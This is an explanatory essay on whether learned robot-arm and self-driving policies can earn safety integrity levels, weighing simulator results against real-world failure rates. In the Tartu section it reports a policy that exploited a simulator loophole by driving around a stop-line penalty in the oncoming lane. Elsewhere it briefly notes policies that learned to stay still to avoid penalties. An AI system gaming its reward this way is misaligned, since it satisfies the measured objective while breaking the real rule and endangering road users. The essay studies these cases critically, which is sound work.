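Once developers can simulate 300 million hours in a few weeks of computing, what they can show is limited by how closely failures in the simulator match failures in the real world, not by the amount of testing.

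The rule of three requires trials that represent the conditions of use. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that image collections rarely meet this requirement, because their makers choose how many pictures of each kind to include. They cite classifiers that did much worse on new test images, even though researchers had collected these in the same way as the originals. A hospital that tests a model on every X-ray it took in a year comes much closer to a random sample, provided that next year's X-rays are similar. A simulator draws its arenas at random from a distribution that a programmer wrote, so the limit it provides is valid for that distribution but does not directly apply to a warehouse.

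Two simulators can also disagree about the same robot. Tomilin and colleagues trained the four-legged ant in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium with the same speed limit. Both versions ended with similar rewards and with costs near 25, but the ant reached its final level after about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The training software and the way each simulator calculates contact between objects differed slightly. Agreement this close is good enough for ranking algorithms, but it is no evidence about events that happen once in $10^8$ hours, which might depend on exactly how a foot slips.

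A simulation can't count failures whose causes it leaves out, such as a loose cable or a child running into the warehouse. Writing $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ for the rate of failures that the simulator reproduces correctly and $\lambda_{\text{missing}}$ for the rest,

$$\lambda_{\text{real}} = \lambda_{\text{sim}} + \lambda_{\text{missing}}$$

Simulation can lower the limit on $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ as far as the computing budget allows. A purely statistical limit on $\lambda_{\text{missing}}$ has to come from real operation, where the earlier calculation still applies. If a hundred robots work around the clock for a year without a failure, the limit is about $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour. That is enough for SIL 1 but not for SIL 2, even if the simulated failure rate is zero.

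### A robot arm with a safety integrity level

Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) have already assigned a SIL to a learned policy. In *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, they trained a robot arm to pick up a cube, with and without an obstacle in the way. Cobots are collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. Some of the researchers work for Pilz, which makes industrial safety equipment, and a safety expert there helped decide the SIL.

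The team compared an ordinary policy with a "safety-driven" one, which received penalties during training for colliding or moving too fast. They trained both in simulation and then ran them on a real arm without further training. Both policies received SIL 2.

The assignment is based on 500 simulated episodes, in which the team raised the work surface and enlarged the cube to provoke failures, and on about 20 real trials in each of the two scenarios. The team divided the number of collisions and speed violations by the total number of steps and treated the result as the probability of failure on demand.

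| | Ordinary policy, simulation | Safety-driven policy, simulation | Ordinary policy, real arm | Safety-driven policy, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per violation | 594 | 550 | 440 | 742 |
| "Probability of failure on demand" | 0.0017 | 0.0018 | 0.0023 | 0.0013 |

These probabilities fall between 0.001 and 0.01, which is the SIL 2 band for functions that act on demand. But the calculation counts every control step as a demand, which means the arm is in continuous operation, so IEC 61508 would apply its hourly limit. Even if the arm acted only once per second, one violation in 742 steps would mean almost five violations an hour. The SIL 2 limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the arm would exceed it by a factor of nearly five million.

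Abbas and colleagues describe the failures as non-hazardous. If this is correct, the failures can neither support nor rule out a SIL, which depends on dangerous failures. The test would instead have to measure how often hazardous failures occur. If none occurred in the 40 or so real trials, the rule of three would limit their probability to about 7.5% per trial, which is too high to establish SIL 2 even if each trial counted as a single demand. If none occurred in the 500 simulated episodes, the limit would be 0.6%. This is within the SIL 2 band only if demands arise about once a year or less and the simulator is accurate.

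The team's own measurements suggest that it was not. With no obstacle present, the safety-driven policy averaged 0.04 collisions per episode in simulation and 0.4 on the real arm. Speed violations rose from 0.018 per episode to 1.05. The comparison is inexact because the simulated figures are averages over tests throughout training, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase in collisions. Abbas and colleagues suspect the simulator's physics engine, particularly how it calculates contact forces.

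The penalties helped in some respects. When an obstacle was in the way, the real arm hit it in about 5% of trials under the safety-driven policy, compared with 32% under the ordinary one. The safety-driven policy also picked up the cube more often, although it succeeded in only a quarter of real trials without the obstacle and 16% with it. The trials support a comparison of the two training methods but fall far short of supporting SIL 2 for either policy. A real installation would surround such an arm with emergency stops and safety scanners, which could legitimately have their own SILs.

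## The lowest failure rates reached in simulated driving

Some policies for simulated driving, trained without a cost budget, fail far less often than the robots in the safety benchmarks. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports simulated cars that averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The policy learned by self-play, driving among copies of itself.

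### 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

The simulator, Gigaflow, fills maps of city roads with up to 150 road users at a time, each with its own destination. One neural network controls all of them, from pedestrians to heavy trucks. The simulator gives the network the positions and speeds of nearby road users and the shape of the road, so it does not have to interpret camera images. The training data includes no human driving.

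The reward is 1 for each waypoint reached, with penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh driving. The collision penalty grows with speed:

$$R_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,v)$$

Here $v$ is the speed in metres per second, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 3 that the simulator draws for each driver at the start of an episode. At 10 metres per second, the crash penalty equals the reward for one waypoint for the most reckless driver and four waypoints for the most careful. The network receives only its own driver's $\alpha$, so it learns a range of driving styles and has to handle other drivers without information about their styles. In Gigaflow, up to 5% of drivers are also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard at random moments.

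A full training run has a trillion steps of 0.3 seconds each, or about 9,500 years of driving and 1.6 billion kilometres. It takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

### From kilometres to failures per hour

For the long test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put 50 cars on a map for ten minutes at a time. They set every driver to the highest collision penalty, removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion and let the cars act 15 times a second instead of about three. Each car also behaved as if it were 10 centimetres larger on every side. On average, a car drove for 17.5 simulated years before an incident, defined as any collision or departure from the road.

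That is about 153,000 hours, which gives

$$\text{speed} = \frac{3{,}000{,}000 \text{ km}}{153{,}000 \text{ h}} \approx 20 \text{ km/h} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{rate} = \frac{1}{153{,}000 \text{ h}} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

If every incident were a dangerous failure, this rate would fall in the SIL 1 band, between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ per hour. The result depends on the low average speed. Cars that covered the same distance between incidents at 60 km/h would have one every 50,000 hours, which is too often for SIL 1.

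But an incident is not the same as a dangerous failure. Straying over the edge of an empty road counts as an incident, while running a red light without hitting anything does not. The simulated cars also had far better information than a real car would. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues caution that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception, so the rate excludes crashes caused by, for example, a camera missing a cyclist.

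The paper does not state how many hours of driving went into the average, or give a margin of error. A long test should have been feasible. The network can make about 7.4 million decisions a second, so at 15 decisions per second of driving, it could cover roughly 56 years of driving in an hour of computing if the rest of the simulation keeps up. About three hours of computing would then produce ten incidents, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third.

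Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that, with failures this rare, even very rare simulator bugs would dominate the count, so they watched videos of crashes and fixed the causes over many rounds. Most of the remaining departures from the road came from thin gaps in the map between neighbouring lanes, some less than a millimetre wide.

### Human crash rates

American drivers travel about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, according to 2021 government figures quoted by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. They also quote a study that found one crash every 24,800 kilometres among ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Gigaflow's 3 million kilometres is 3.6 times the national figure and about 120 times the San Francisco figure. The two human figures differ by a factor of 33, partly because police reports leave out many minor collisions and probably also because San Francisco is a difficult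 place to drive.

Human drivers would also miss SIL 1 on the literal reading. At 20 km/h, one crash per 829,000 kilometres is $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$ crashes per hour, and the hourly rate rises with speed.

These comparisons do not show that the simulated cars are safer than people, because real drivers had to deal with rain, worn tyres and other people's mistakes. However, Gigaflow counted every scrape and every departure from the road, most of which a human driver would never report to the police.

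### A crash every half hour

Self-play does not always produce such low rates. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) trained a much smaller network for a billion steps of 0.1 seconds, or about three years of driving. It used nine-second scenes of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. The policy controlled the vehicles in each scene, and each vehicle had to reach the place where the real one had ended up.

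In 10,000 new scenes, an average of 0.44% of the vehicles in a scene collided and 0.31% left the road. Excluding vehicles that started next to their goals and barely had to move, 0.5% collided. That is one collision in 200 nine-second trips, or one every 30 minutes, as Cornelisse and colleagues also report. This rate is about 300,000 times Gigaflow's incident rate. About 9% of scenes had at least one vehicle that crashed, left the road or failed to arrive in time.

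Many of the worst scenes involved roundabouts, tight corners or crowded junctions. The policy also did badly in situations that were rare in training. When Cornelisse and colleagues placed the goals behind the vehicles in 13 scenes, the share of vehicles that reached them fell from 100% to 53.5%, and 10% collided. After 15 minutes of extra training on those scenes, every vehicle reached its goal. The policy could learn the manoeuvre quickly, but no one could have told from its low average crash rate that it needed to.

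### An attempt to bring the method to Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a self-play policy that they want to use in a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They followed Gigaflow's general approach but used a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. They limited the tyres' grip because early versions of the policy took bends at impossible speeds. They also varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, without giving the policy this information. A policy trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in another simulator, CARLA.

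They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One, called Deep Sets, resembles Gigaflow's design but has some memory of earlier steps. The other is a Transformer, which can relate every nearby object to every other. Each trained for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. The Transformer is slower to run, so it completed less driving in that time.

The table compares them with Gigaflow. The CARLA scores are out of 100 and come from three sets of test routes. Waymax simulates scenes from the Waymo dataset, and in these tests a simple formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controls the other cars.

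| Policy | Driving experience | CARLA scores | Waymax scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 630 years | 30, 27, 18 | 4.32% |
| Transformer | 57 years | 29, 17, 23 | 2.20% |
| Gigaflow | 9,500 years | 93, 99, 92 | 0.43% |

The Transformer scored poorly on CARLA mainly because it often ran red lights, ignored stop signs, took wrong turns or got stuck, none of which would appear in a count of collisions and departures from the road. It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did.

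Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the policy's red-light violations. They estimate that about 84% occurred because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light changes. In the other 16%, the policy exploited a loophole in the training simulator, which penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy drove around it in the oncoming lane.

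Stop-sign violations had a different cause, since the policy had no reward for stopping at the signs. Yield signs outnumber stop signs in Tartu, and the map does not distinguish the two. In 62% of the 117 violations that the researchers watched, there was no other vehicle that the car needed to interact with. In 24%, the car yielded but stopped before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

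The policy did better in some of the situations the researchers built on the Tartu map. It turned from the wrong lane in only one of 128 tests. It was less reliable at crossings, where it stopped in 39% of tests when a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, passed behind them in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%.

Sisask and colleagues conclude that the collision and off-road rates are still too high for real traffic. The policy also assumes perfect knowledge of its surroundings, whereas a real car's sensors make errors and cannot detect what is behind walls. The study did not repeat Gigaflow's long test, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of 3 million kilometres.

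### Is traffic made of copies too easy?

In Gigaflow's long test, every car ran the same policy with the same cautious settings. If two of these cars approach a junction, each is likely to do what the other is prepared for, but a human driver may not.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for their own policies. They trained some by self-play alone. For others, they first trained a model to imitate a small amount of recorded human driving, then penalised the self-play policy for straying too far from that model. All had about 63 years of simulated experience. They tested each policy in 10,000 new nine-second scenes, first among copies of itself and then among recorded human drivers, who follow their original paths and cannot react. A recorded car may hit the policy's car from behind,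 so the last column counts only collisions the policy caused.

| Human driving used in training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Collisions the policy caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With 30 hours of human driving, the collision rate among copies of the policy rounded to 0.0%, so it was below 0.05%. Among recorded drivers, the same policy caused a collision in 0.8% of scenes, or about one every 19 minutes, which is at least 16 times the rate among copies. Going from 30 minutes of human driving to 30 hours almost eliminated collisions among copies but did not reduce those the policy caused among recorded drivers. Some of the remaining collisions may be artefacts of replaying recordings, because a real driver would sometimes have braked.

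The Tartu experiments show that copies can avoid crashes while breaking the rules. Sisask and colleagues built 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, even though the yield line was for the other car. Hiding the line changed the outcome in only one case. Two copies can drive this way without colliding, but a person on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

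Cusumano-Towner and colleagues defend Gigaflow's result on the grounds that its policy trained among reckless and erratic drivers and did well in other traffic too. On Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In all the others, either the scene began with the policy's car already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian, or a formula-controlled car did something the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into it. The recorded human journeys register a collision in 0.61% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish a very good driver from a perfect one.

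The scenes last eight seconds each, or 98 hours in total. Five avoidable collisions in that time is one every 20 hours, nearly 8,000 times Gigaflow's incident rate among copies. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because each scene starts the car in the middle of traffic it has had no chance to prepare for. Even with no failures, 98 hours would show only that the rate is below about 0.03 per hour, by the rule of three. The objection therefore remains unanswered, and the figure of 3 million kilometres applies only to traffic made up of careful copies.

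### Why the safety benchmarks look so much worse

The best-supported explanation is the amount of training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy at several stages of training on a motorway with all but one lane blocked. After 100 million steps, five times the length of Wagner and colleagues' runs, the cars still left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion steps, cars in the lane furthest from the gap sometimes merged. After 100 billion steps, all the cars got through reliably. The policy needed the full trillion steps to pass a harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without lights.

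Longer training also provides more failures to learn from when failures are rare. Even if Gigaflow's cars had started with their final, low incident rate, 9,500 years of training would have included about 540 incidents. One of Wagner and colleagues' runs lasts about 111 hours at 0.02 seconds per step. At the same hourly rate, the chance of even one incident in that run would be less than one in a thousand.

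Gigaflow also discards the least informative training steps, about 80% of the total, in which the outcome almost exactly matched the network's prediction. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared shorter training runs with and without this filter. Without it, the policy stopped improving at a much lower score on one set of CARLA routes, and the cars failed to reach up to 5% of their goals in time.

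More driving experience does not guarantee fewer crashes, because other factors can outweigh it. In the Tartu study, Deep Sets had 11 times as much experience as the Transformer but collided twice as often on Waymax. The networks' designs also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of experience.

Using penalties instead of budgets may also matter. A fixed penalty keeps discouraging crashes however rare they become, whereas a Lagrangian penalty relaxes once the policy is within budget. This may be why the fixed penalty had the lower cost in the CRAX goal task. Ray and colleagues objected that nobody can work out the right penalty beforehand. Gigaflow avoids this problem by training with a range of penalties and letting the user choose one afterwards. But a penalty that never relaxes cannot be the whole explanation, because Lagrangian methods with a budget of zero also have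 one and still had frequent violations.

In the Tartu study, about half of all collisions late in training involved a driver whose collision penalty was in the lowest tenth of the range. Such drivers appear in only 19% of pairs, so those pairs collided about four times as often as the rest. Raising the penalty for leaving the road beyond a quarter of its maximum made no further difference to how often drivers left it. A stronger penalty helps, but these effects are tiny compared with the difference between a crash every half hour and one every 17.5 years.

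None of these studies measured the effect of ending an episode at a crash. Sisask and colleagues ended a driver's run after a collision if the driver's collision penalty was in the upper half of the range, so the driver also lost all later reward. Safety Gym's robots continue after a violation, and Cornelisse and colleagues let vehicles continue after a crash in their 2025 study. They discuss stopping or removing the vehicles instead, but give no results for either. They warn that vehicles that keep collecting penalties early in training may learn to stay still, much as CPO's car stayed away from the goals when its budget was zero.

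The tasks also differ. On a road, a car can reach its destination without touching anything and can usually brake if it gets into trouble, and other drivers try to avoid it. Safety Gym places hazards at random, sometimes directly between the robot and its goal, and they never move out of the way.

A much longer run on one of the safety benchmarks could distinguish between these explanations. At the speed of Tomilin and colleagues' training run in CRAX, a trillion steps would take about 19 days on one graphics processor. If a policy trained with a fixed penalty still entered hazards regularly after that many steps, the amount of training alone could not explain Gigaflow's result. A second run of the same length with a budget of zero would show whether the form of the constraint matters.
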